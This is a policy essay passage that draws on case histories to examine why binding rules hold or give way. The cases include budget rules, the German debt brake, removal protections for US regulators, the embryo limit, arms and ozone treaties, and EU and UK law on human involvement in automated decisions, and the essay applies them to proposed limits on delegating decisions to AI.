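Most constitutions don't last long enough to raise the earlier question of why voters in 2046 should accept a rule made in 2026. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated that national constitutions since 1789 have typically lasted 19 years. By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson had calculated that a constitution should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could govern the next.

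Constitutions tended to last longer when more groups had taken part in making them, when they were detailed, and when they were easier to amend. The last finding goes against the intuition that a strong commitment is one that nobody can change. When people need a different rule but cannot amend the existing one, they may replace the whole document. A ban on AI decisions that allowed no revision could likewise be scrapped entirely, including its useful parts.

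Flexibility is hard to measure. Two constitutions with the same amendment procedure can change at very different rates, and Ginsburg and Melton later argued that a country's habits of amendment matter more than its formal procedure. Stable countries may simply be the ones that amend their constitutions instead of replacing them. A constitution's survival also doesn't prove that rulers obey it, since a dictator can ignore a constitution without repealing it.

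In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg directly compared the rights that constitutions promise with how governments behave. Constitutional protection of free speech and bans on torture were associated with little or no improvement in practice. Rights that people exercise through organisations, notably the rights to form unions and political parties and to practise a religion, were associated with larger improvements. A union has members, money and lawyers, and it loses its purpose if the government takes the right away. A person whom the police mistreat usually lacks these resources.

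Reverse causation is possible here too, because countries with powerful unions are more likely to write union rights into their constitutions. Chilton and Versteeg used several statistical methods and case studies to address this, but they could not assign constitutions at random. They also found that a government determined to repress the organisations can crush them, so these rights delay repression more than they prevent it.

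Proposals for AI often take the weaker form. For example, a right to have a person decide your benefit claim belongs to each claimant separately, and few claimants will know if a caseworker approved the AI system's answer in four seconds. A law could also give a union or a patients' association the right to inspect the system and to sue if reviewers never overrule it. Seip's warning about people who bind others applies to such groups, which might keep defending human review after it stopped helping claimants.

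### What recurs, and what selection does to it

Four features appear repeatedly in these studies: outsiders can detect a breach, the monitor doesn't answer to the person tempted to break the rule, an organised group will defend the rule, and there is a lawful way to change it.

| Rule | A visible breach | Monitor | Defender | Lawful change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank independence | The government sacks the governor or forces the bank to lend | Investors and the press | Financial firms, where they dislike inflation | A new central bank law |
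| Budget limits | The deficit exceeds a published number | Statistics offices and fiscal councils | Often nobody with much power | An escape clause or a new limit |
| Term limits | The president stays past a known date | The whole country | Opposition parties and crowds | A constitutional amendment |
| Organisational rights | The government bans a union, party or church | The organisation itself | Its members | A constitutional amendment |

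Budget rules have the best measures of compliance and often a professional monitor, yet EU governments broke theirs almost half of the time. Those rules mostly lack a group that has the power to object and suffers immediately when a government breaks them. Four kinds of rule are too few to prove that having such a group matters more than measurement, but Posen's study and Chilton and Versteeg's study also suggest that it does.

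The evidence on lawful change is more mixed. Flexible constitutions last longer, but presidents who escape term limits mostly do so by amendment. One way to keep the flexibility is to delay changes so that the people who make them don't benefit immediately. Under the US Constitution, for example, a change to congressional pay takes effect only after the next election. A legislature could likewise provide that any repeal of its limits on AI takes effect only after the next election, which would work much like the two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott proposed.

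Selection weakens almost every causal claim in these studies. Societies that adopt a rule differ from those that don't, often in the attitude the rule is supposed to produce. The claim that central bank independence lowers inflation has withstood the most scrutiny, but it still relies on assumptions about neighbouring countries. The average effect of budget rules disappeared under a similar test. If a country with a strict AI law delegates decisions to AI slowly, the law may not be the cause, because a cautious public could have produced both.

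Counts of how often governments broke their rules are less affected by this problem, because they don't require knowing what effect a rule had. If mostly willing governments adopt rules, reluctant ones would presumably break them more often. But some governments adopt rules because lenders insist or because their finances are already in trouble, and they may break them more often than a typical country would. Nobody yet knows which kind of government would be first to adopt a binding limit on AI decisions.

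## Case histories of rules that held and rules that gave way

Compliance rates show how often governments break their rules, but not what people do once keeping a rule becomes painful. This section examines eight rules that people were strongly tempted to break at a known time, and whose outcomes are well documented. The rules restrain budgets, presidents, scientists and armies. They were chosen for variety, not at random, so they can't be used to estimate how often such rules hold.

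Famous cases can also mislead, because a rule usually becomes famous by collapsing in public or succeeding against expectations. Historians pay less attention to rules that people quietly obey or ignore. Some rules look strong only because nobody has yet had much reason to break them.

A rule can stop restraining people in four ways. In an open repeal, people with the authority to change the rule publicly abolish it, weaken it or withdraw from it. In a redefinition, the text survives, but officials reinterpret a word or a number until the forbidden act no longer counts as forbidden. In a secret breach, officials break the rule and hide the breach. In a justified revision, they change the rule because they have learned something that bears on its purpose. Outsiders can easily confuse a justified revision with an open repeal, since both happen in public and politicians give reasons for both.

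### The deficit targets that Congress kept moving

By 1985 the US federal deficit exceeded $200 billion. Most members of Congress wanted it to fall, but each had reason to protect spending their own voters liked. The Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, which its co-sponsor Warren Rudman called "a bad idea whose time has come", set a limit on the deficit that would fall from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If forecasts put the deficit well above the limit, automatic cuts would follow, half from defence and half from other programmes. Social Security and several other programmes were exempt.

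The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 required spending cuts when the deficit exceeded set targets, and it gave the job of ordering them to the Comptroller General, who runs Congress's auditing office. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* that ordering cuts was an executive act, which Congress could not entrust to an official it had the power to remove. The drafters had foreseen this challenge and included a fallback under which Congress would vote on the cuts itself, but this returned the decision to the legislators the law was meant to restrain.

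Congress restored the automatic cuts in 1987 by giving the White House budget office the job of triggering them. The same law postponed the balanced-budget deadline to 1993 and raised the deficit limit for 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion. The limits applied to forecast deficits, not final ones, so an optimistic forecast was enough to avoid the cuts. Congress also moved a military payday by a few days to shift the cost into an earlier budget year. The deficit in 1990 was $221 billion, compared with a limit of $36 billion in the original law and $100 billion in the revised one.

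By the autumn of 1990 the law would have required cuts of roughly a third in many programmes. Hardly anyone was willing to carry them out, so the threat was no longer credible. Congress and President George H. W. Bush replaced the deficit targets with caps on annual spending and a requirement to pay for new benefits or tax cuts. These rules worked better for most of the 1990s, partly because they applied to Congress's own decisions, whereas a recession could push the deficit over its limit without any action by Congress. Once the budget was in surplus, Congress began to evade the new rules too, and it let them expire in 2002.

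The original targets may still have done some good. The deficit fell from about 5 percent of GDP in 1985 to less than 3 percent in 1989, though partly because of economic growth. Congress also learned from the failure and began to write rules about its own decisions. The 1990 repeal was therefore partly a surrender and partly a justified revision. A limit on a country's overall dependence on AI would have the same weakness as the deficit targets, because dependence could grow through thousands of private choices. A list of decisions that ministries may not delegate would be more like the spending caps.

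### The German debt brake

Germany added a limit on government borrowing, the debt brake, to its constitution in 2009 to stop governments from borrowing for popular spending and leaving later taxpayers to repay it. Uebelmesser (2023), in *Why Karlsruhe rejected the German budget*, explains that the debt brake has applied in its current form since 2016, after a transitional phase, and limits federal borrowing to 0.35 percent of GDP, adjusted for the business cycle. Changing it takes a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament.

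The limit is stricter than it sounds. If a government borrows the same share of GDP every year, its debt eventually settles at roughly that share divided by the economy's nominal growth rate. With nominal growth of 3 percent, borrowing 0.35 percent of GDP a year leads to debt of about 12 percent of GDP, while borrowing 3 percent a year leads to about 100 percent.

An escape clause lets parliament exceed the limit in a natural catastrophe or an unusual emergency beyond the state's control. Parliament used the clause during the pandemic, and in 2021 it authorised €60 billion of extra borrowing that turned out not to be needed. In early 2022 the governing coalition moved the unused borrowing authority into a climate fund, so the government could borrow the money in later years while counting it as 2021 debt.

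This was an attempt at redefinition, and it failed because 197 opposition members of parliament from the Christian Democratic bloc took the case to Germany's highest court. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023) gives three grounds for the ruling, each sufficient by itself. Parliament had not adequately shown how the climate projects were connected to the pandemic. It may use emergency borrowing only in the year for which it has declared the emergency. And it had passed the change after the budget year ended. Waldhoff, in *The Debt Brake as a Means of Intertemporally Safeguarding Freedom*, describes the judgment as the Court's first authoritative interpretation of the rule.

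The judges left parliament to decide how much emergency borrowing is proportionate, but required it to give more detailed reasons the longer a crisis lasts, including whether its earlier measures worked. A rule on AI could similarly require a government that suspends the rule because of a rival's progress to declare the emergency again every year, with a fuller explanation each time.

The ruling left a large hole in the budget, and a dispute over how to fill it helped bring down the government in November 2024. The Christian Democrats had gone to court to defend the debt brake. During the election campaign, their leader, Friedrich Merz, disavowed any intention to reform it, according to neglobal.eu's *Germany removes key debt brake budget limits in historic move*. After winning in February 2025, with Russia's war in Ukraine continuing and American protection in doubt, he agreed to loosen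 it, and his party led the effort.

Noerr's *German Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending* (2025) explains that Merz's bloc and the Social Democrats needed the Greens' support for a two-thirds majority in the outgoing parliament. In the newly elected parliament, even those three groups would have fallen short. They therefore recalled the old parliament, which passed the amendment on 18 March with 512 votes. Oppenhoff's *Bundestag adopts historic fiscal package* (2025) notes that members of four other parties filed urgent court applications against the session, without success. The two-thirds requirement stayed in force throughout, but the amendment met it in a parliament whose successor voters had already elected.

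The amendment to Germany's debt brake allows unlimited borrowing for defence and security spending above 1 percent of GDP and creates a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects. It also lets the state governments borrow a combined 0.35 percent of GDP. In *How the debt brake could be developed further*, the Bundesbank, the country's central bank, calculates that the old limits would have brought debt well below 60 percent of GDP. It expects debt under the new limits to reach about 90 percent in 2040 and to exceed 100 percent after that.

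This revision was arguably justified. Bruegel's *What does German debt brake reform mean for Europe?* (2025) called the reform good news for Germany and Europe and expected the debt to remain sustainable. The defence exemption responded to a real change in Germany's security. But it has no upper limit or end date, so it allows more borrowing than that change alone would justify.

The case for the infrastructure fund is weaker, because the government appears to have used much of it for other purposes. Maria Martinez of Reuters reported in March 2026 that one research institute estimated that 86 percent of the money was diverted in the first year, and another estimated 95 percent. The finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, denied misusing it, according to the German broadcaster DW. The German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government independently, had also found in *Anchoring additionality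 and transparency in the Special Fund to improve growth prospects* that most of the planned spending was not additional. The council accepted that borrowing for defence and infrastructure could be justified in principle, but warned that governments could easily get around the earmarking. Calling ordinary spending "infrastructure" is another redefinition, this time under the loosened rule.

The two-thirds requirement now protects the looser version of the debt brake. The coalition promised a commission on reforming the brake, but in April Reuters (2026), citing a newspaper, reported that the commission's members could not agree. The commission's report had not appeared by August, according to the Bundesbank's *Public finances* (2026). A legislature that entrenches a rule on AI should therefore make emergency exemptions expire automatically, because a later parliament may otherwise need a supermajority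 to end one.

Before 2025, the debt brake helped reduce German public debt, which fell from about 80 percent of GDP in 2010 to about 60 percent in 2019, although low interest rates and steady growth also contributed a good deal. Low debt made it easier to borrow for defence when the need arose. Critics say the rule also led Germany to neglect its railways and bridges, and part of the new borrowing is meant to repair them.

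### Officials whom a president cannot freely dismiss

A legislature can also give the power to a guardian and protect that guardian from dismissal. In the central bank studies, this protection seemed to be one of the few legal features that mattered. In 1914 Congress gave it to members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. A president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld the restriction in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*.

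Presidents are tempted to replace regulators who disagree with them. In 2025 President Donald Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, telling them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, judges cases and sues on behalf of the United States, so the president must be able to remove its commissioners.

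The restriction had been weakening for decades. In 1935 the Court classified the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the justices began to doubt that description in the 1980s, and after 2010 they refused to extend the precedent to new kinds of agency. After this slow redefinition, the 2026 ruling openly repealed the restriction. In the majority's view, the Constitution had never allowed it, so they would not call the repeal giving in to temptation. The three dissenters thought the historical evidence was much more mixed.

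Members of dozens of similar agencies have probably lost their protection too. Congress had given those agencies wide powers partly because presidents could not control them, and the agencies still have the powers. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that Congress might now need a veto-proof majority to take those powers back. Similarly, a law might let a ministry delegate decisions to an AI system as long as an independent inspector can halt it. If a court later strikes down the inspector's independence, the delegation may continue without the safeguard. The drafters could prevent this by stating that the permission to delegate ends if the inspector loses that independence.

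On the same day, the Court ruled five to four that governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keep their protection against removal without cause. Trump had tried to remove one governor, Lisa Cook, in August 2025, citing allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. She denies them and argues that he wants to force the bank to lower borrowing costs. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the president must give a governor notice and a chance to respond before removing her, and that courts may keep her in office while she challenges the removal.

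The majority distinguished the Federal Reserve from the FTC by pointing to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had also kept out of politicians' control. The Court had made the same distinction in an earlier interim order, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in Cook's case, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. The majority also worried about casting doubt on one of the world's most important financial institutions. That fits Posen's theory that independence lasts where powerful interests want it, but doesn't prove that those interests influenced the judges.

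The Federal Reserve's test is not over, because the Court did not decide what counts as "cause". It set a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported in October that the president had set up a panel to question Cook. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) lists its three members as his chief economic adviser and two other officials he appointed. Cook's lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made and said she would not attend. The hearing is now set for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

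Cook is still in office more than 15 months after the president tried to remove her. If the panel recommends her dismissal and the courts accept its reasons too readily, the statute will still require cause but will no longer protect anyone. This redefinition would be harder to reverse than an unlawful firing, because the president would have followed the procedure the Court laid down.

An American AI regulator would struggle to get even this much protection. If it issued rules and brought cases against companies, it would look more like the FTC than the Federal Reserve, and it has no predecessor from the 1790s. The Congressional Research Service lists some methods Congress could still use, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote within the commission. These slow an agency down, and a president or Senate could paralyse it by leaving seats empty. Paralysis would leave people in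 charge, perhaps for too long, if reserved decisions could not be delegated without the regulator's approval, but it would remove the restriction if anyone could delegate them until the regulator objected.

### Fourteen days in a dish

In the 1970s scientists learned to create human embryos outside the body, which raised the question of how long they should be allowed to study them. An American ethics board proposed a limit of 14 days in 1979. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the same limit in 1984, and Britain made it law in 1990. At about 14 days an embryo develops the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the body's future axis, and soon loses the ability to split into twins. Many other countries adopted the limit in laws or guidelines.

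Scientists obeyed the 14-day limit on growing human embryos for decades, but their compliance is weak evidence of its strength, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. The limit was first really tested in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days. Both teams stopped because of the limit, giving up results that they might have been the first to obtain.

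The pressure to change the rule grew quickly. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines influence funders and journals, removed longer embryo culture from its list of prohibited activities. The society asked for public discussion and said that specialised reviewers could consider such research only where it had broad public support and local law allowed it. Supporters of a longer limit argue that some birth defects and causes of miscarriage arise in the third and fourth weeks, and that scientists have very few other ways to study that period.

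Whether this revision was justified depends on what the limit was for. If it was a compromise between the benefits of research and public unease, larger benefits are a good reason to reconsider it. If it marked a moral boundary, the case for revising it was weaker, because scientists had learned nothing new about the embryo's moral status, only that crossing the boundary had become possible and useful. People could have the same argument over decisions that a law reserves for humans rather than AI. A legislature could reduce the confusion by recording whether it reserves a decision because AI is still unreliable or because it thinks a person should make it however good AI becomes.

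National law has been more stable than the guidelines. British law still sets the 14-day limit. In 2024 the country's fertility regulator proposed extending it to 28 days, but only Parliament can make that change. German law goes further and forbids research that destroys embryos. The loosened guidelines have the most effect in places such as the United States, where federal law restricts public funding for embryo research but sets no time limit on privately funded work.

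Scientists have also found a way around the limit. Since 2023, several laboratories have used stem cells to build structures that resemble embryos about two weeks old. Britain's 14-day limit does not clearly cover these models, because Parliament had embryos from eggs in mind when it wrote the law. Australian regulators decided in 2021 that one type of embryo model counted as an embryo, since the legal definition there depends partly on what the structure could develop into. A rule that defines AI by its present methods could similarly fail to cover later ones, but a rule about who makes a decision would still apply to them.

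The limit was useful even where it may now loosen, because it gave the public a clear assurance that helped embryo research proceed in Britain despite strong opposition.

### Leaving the landmine convention

Landmines let a small army defend a long border cheaply, but they keep killing civilians for decades. Under the Ottawa Convention of 1997, more than 160 countries gave up anti-personnel mines and agreed to destroy their stockpiles. Russia, China and the United States never joined. A member may leave after six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

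Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested the convention in countries bordering Russia. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice to withdraw, and Finland's parliament approved the decision by 157 votes to 18. The withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five countries left openly and followed the treaty's own procedure. Ukraine could not leave because it was already at war, so it announced a suspension, which the treaty does not allow. Several other members objected.

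The ban on leaving during a war was supposed to keep countries bound by the treaty when it mattered most. It also gave countries that feared a war a reason to leave before one began. An AI agreement that locked its members in once a crisis started could likewise lead them to rush to leave at the first sign of trouble. Countries might be less eager to leave if the treaty offered a narrower option, such as a temporary exemption for one stretch of border.

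The five governments argued that the threat had changed and that they could not give up a weapon Russia was using. They withdrew in response to a rival's behaviour, not to new evidence about the danger to civilians that had led to the ban. A country facing invasion may reasonably accept more risk to civilians. But the withdrawals suggest that a restriction on military AI would be under most strain in the countries nearest to a hostile power that had not accepted it.

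The convention achieved a great deal before the withdrawals. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and recorded casualties worldwide fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, before new wars pushed them up again. Finland had destroyed about a million mines, so after leaving the treaty it would have to buy new ones or restart production before it could lay any. Most countries are still members.

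### The germ weapons treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and bans countries from developing, producing or storing biological weapons. Each government was tempted to keep a weapon that its rivals had given up. The treaty had no inspectors. A member that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

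The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments were suspicious but could not prove the real cause. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

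This secret breach lasted nearly two decades. Inspections might have made it harder but could not have ruled it out, because the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon. Members spent years negotiating a system of checks, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. A ministry that secretly relied on AI would be even harder to catch, because it would need no unusual buildings or materials and its officials could continue to sign every decision.

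The lack of verification also harmed countries that obeyed. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but some Soviet scientists believed the Americans were still cheating, and the treaty gave the Americans no way to prove otherwise. In the earlier example of two countries that each hold back only if they expect the other to, a false belief in either country that the other was delegating would be enough to make both delegate.

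The treaty had some value despite the breach. Today no government openly defends having biological weapons, and most countries have never tried to make them. But many might have avoided such unpredictable weapons even without a treaty, and the treaty may have made other governments less alert to the Soviet programme.

### How the ozone treaty held

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, useful chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans, but they damaged the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. A country that kept using them got all the benefit and shared the later harm with everyone else. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit production and consumption, and industrial countries were to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

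Several features reduced the temptation to break this promise. Chemical companies developed substitutes, so giving up CFCs became cheaper over time. The treaty made exceptions for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and later received money to help them do so. Members had to stop trading in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so countries that stayed out stood to lose access to a market. In the resource game of Hauser and colleagues, by contrast, players whom the vote did not bind gained by taking more. Every country eventually joined the ozone treaty.

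The schedule was also easy to change. Expert panels review the science and the available technology at least every four years. Members can then vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the decision binds every member without ratification by each parliament. In 1990 they replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996. Both changes were justified because evidence of damage to the ozone layer had grown stronger and substitutes had improved.

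The treaty has also survived a secret breach. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Countries had reported almost no production, but independent scientists detected the emissions by sampling the air. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. China tightened its enforcement, and emissions soon fell sharply. The ozone layer is recovering, and scientists projected in a 2022 assessment that it would return to its 1980 state over most of the world by about 2040.

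Limits on AI would lack two of these advantages. Atmospheric measurements can reveal CFC emissions, but they can't show that a ministry has handed a decision to software. Substitutes for CFCs kept improving, which reduced the gain from cheating, whereas better AI increases the gain from delegating. The closest substitute might be an AI system that advises while a person decides, but that is a poor replacement if the person mainly adds delay, and the person's oversight can easily become nominal.

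### The cases compared

| Rule | Temptation | Binding mechanism | Test | Ending so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deficit targets, 1985 | Spending that voters like | Automatic cuts | Large deficits, above all in 1990 | Redefinition, then open repeal, partly justified |
| German debt brake, 2009 | Borrowing from later taxpayers | Constitution and courts | The pandemic, then the threat from Russia | A failed redefinition, then open loosening, partly justified |
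| Protection of FTC commissioners, 1914 | Regulators who share the president's priorities | Dismissal only for cause | Firings in 2025 | Slow redefinition, then open repeal by the Supreme Court |
| Protection of Federal Reserve governors | Lower interest rates | Dismissal only for cause | The attempt to remove Cook | Held so far, with "cause" undefined |
| 14-day embryo limit, 1984 | New discoveries | National laws and professional guidelines | Longer embryo culture from 2016 | Guidelines loosened, with the justification disputed, while laws such as Britain's hold |
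| Landmine convention, 1997 | A cheap border defence | Treaty and destruction of stockpiles | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Open withdrawal by five states, while most remain |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A weapon that rivals lack | Treaty without inspectors | Soviet expansion in the 1970s | Secret breach |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Cheap chemicals | Trade limits, aid and an adjustable schedule | Phase-out, then illegal CFC-11 | Held, with justified revisions |

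In three of these cases, institutions redefined what complied with a rule before the rule was openly repealed or loosened. Congress used optimistic forecasts before it gave up its deficit targets, the Supreme Court reclassified the FTC's powers before it overruled the precedent, and the German government tried to relabel its pandemic borrowing before parliament amended the constitution. Defenders of a limit on AI could therefore watch for changes in what counts as a human decision, since these may come years before any vote on the limit.

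A court can stop a rule from being redefined and still be unable to preserve the rule. After the German court blocked an accounting trick, parliament responded to the pressure to borrow by amending the constitution. That may still be better than the trick, because members of parliament had to vote for the change in public and citizens could see who was responsible.

The timing of a rule change is some evidence of whether it was justified. The ozone panels met on a fixed schedule, whether or not any government wanted a different rule, and could recommend faster cuts as easily as slower ones. German politicians loosened the debt brake less than a month after an election, while they still had the votes. Their haste doesn't prove they were wrong, since a threat can arise between scheduled reviews, but it left little time to separate the urgent part of the package from the rest.

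A rule that eventually gives way can still be worth having if people use the time it provides. The FTC's commissioners had legal protection for more than a century, and the landmine convention kept landmines out of Finland for more than a decade. A limit on AI decisions that lasted only ten years might be enough if researchers used that time to learn how to test the systems, but it would achieve much less if hospitals and ministries meanwhile dismissed the people who knew how to make the decisions.

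## Civilian laws that require a human decision

Laws that keep some decisions with people have existed for almost fifty years. For most of that time, few organisations were tempted to break them, because machines could not judge a loan application or a medical claim well enough. Now that machines often can, several governments have loosened or postponed their laws. They did so without any military threat, mostly to promote economic growth and lower costs for business.

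### From a French law to Article 22

In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identity number. The outcry led to a data protection law in January 1978 that barred courts from using an automated profile of someone's personality to judge that person's behaviour. Officials and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision.

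France still bars automated profiles from court judgments, though until recently few judges probably wanted to use them. It relaxed the rule for officials in 2018, allowing fully automated administrative decisions if the office tells the person concerned and can explain how the system works. The Constitutional Council accepted this but ruled that no such decision may rest solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the office checking them.

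The European Union adopted only the weaker of France's rules. A 1995 directive gave people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated them, for example as workers or borrowers. The European Commission had warned in 1992 that a computer's result can look so objective that officials give it too much weight and abandon their own responsibility. The directive did not cover this problem, known as automation bias, because a decision was not based "solely" on automated processing if an official took part, even one who deferred to the computer.

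The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, keeps that word. Its Article 22 covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may automate such a decision completely only if one of these conditions holds:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- A law authorises it and provides safeguards.
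- The person has explicitly consented.

People who face an automated decision because of a contract or their own consent can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

Article 22 therefore reserves fewer decisions for people than it first appears to. A lender can argue that its contracts require automation, and a government can pass a law authorising its own system. In those cases the article mainly gives people a right to appeal to a human afterwards. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover for violating it, but somebody first has to establish that a machine made the decision.

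### How much a person has to do

A company can try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click a button at the end. Under guidance that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, this counts as human involvement only if the employee has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant information.

A dispute over Uber drivers in the Netherlands tested that standard. Uber had cut off several drivers after its software flagged them for fraud, and said staff in Kraków had reviewed each case. A district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had. A union supported the drivers, which fits Chilton and Versteeg's finding that rights are better protected when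 an organisation defends them.

Another case involved SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, which calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the banks made the decisions. The bank could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA produced it.

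The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to people with low scores. The judges also settled an old argument by holding that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. The ruling strengthened the rule, unlike the reinterpretations by courts and officials that often weakened rules in the earlier case histories.

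Neither ruling gives a number for how much a human must contribute. How often reviewers overrule the system can be a misleading measure of that contribution. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong.

| Reviewer | Decisions overruled | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every mistake | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Overrules 20 at random | 20 | 0.4 on average | 39.2 on average |

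The perfect reviewer and the random one disagree with the system at the same rate, but the random one does more harm than the reviewer who approves everything. A company required to overrule a certain number of decisions could meet that quota by making its results worse. A disagreement rate close to zero is a reason to investigate, but an inspector would then have to check individual cases against the right answers, where those are known.

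The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions, published a study in September 2025 of the flawed assumptions people make about human oversight, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. According to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Green argued that many of these policies rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and may make flawed systems look safer than they are.

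### Britain changes the default

While Britain belonged to the EU, it could not loosen Article 22 by itself. After leaving, it kept the article as ordinary British law, which Parliament could change by a simple majority. The government proposed doing so in 2021, less than two years after Britain left.

Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner and the country's data protection regulator, called the plans a "step backwards" (HSF Kramer's *Legal developments show data privacy trust critical for tech companies* (2021)). Her office suggested extending Article 22 to partly automated decisions, because AI was increasingly shaping decisions that humans took part in. This extension would have dealt with the problem the European Commission saw in 1992. Governments of both main parties instead pursued bills that relaxed the rule.

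The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a ban on automated decisions, which had exceptions, with permission subject to conditions. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* explains that organisations may generally make these decisions as long as people can make representations, obtain meaningful human intervention and challenge the result. The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data (Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*). All of the Act's data protection provisions are now in force, according to the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*.

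A reasonable argument for the change is that a prohibition gives companies a reason to employ a nominal reviewer and pretend that a person decides. According to Chambers, employers can now either admit that a hiring process is automated and provide the safeguards, or redesign it so that people are really involved. Admitting it is easier than it used to be, so more employers may be honest, and applicants who know that software rejected them can ask for a person. The weakness is that each applicant has to notice the problem and ask.

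The Act also defined solely automated decisions in law for the first time, as those with "no meaningful human involvement". Under the regulator's guidance, involvement must be active and more than a token gesture (ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*). But ministers gained the power to specify by regulation when meaningful involvement has taken place. A future government could therefore decide that a quick glance is enough, and it would need Parliament's approval for the regulation but not a new Act. The public would probably be less likely to notice this than any other way of loosening a rule.

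Critics were not persuaded by the safeguards. A member of the House of Lords said in December 2024 that many people in civil society thought the new article reduced protection (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024)). Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making" (Computer Weekly). Government officials use automated systems to help decide which marriages to investigate as shams and to trigger fraud investigations into disabled people who claim benefits, as the Law Gazette reported before the change.

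In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, asked the government to tighten the law again. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee held that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not amount to meaningful involvement (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026)). In its view, a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective judgment that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

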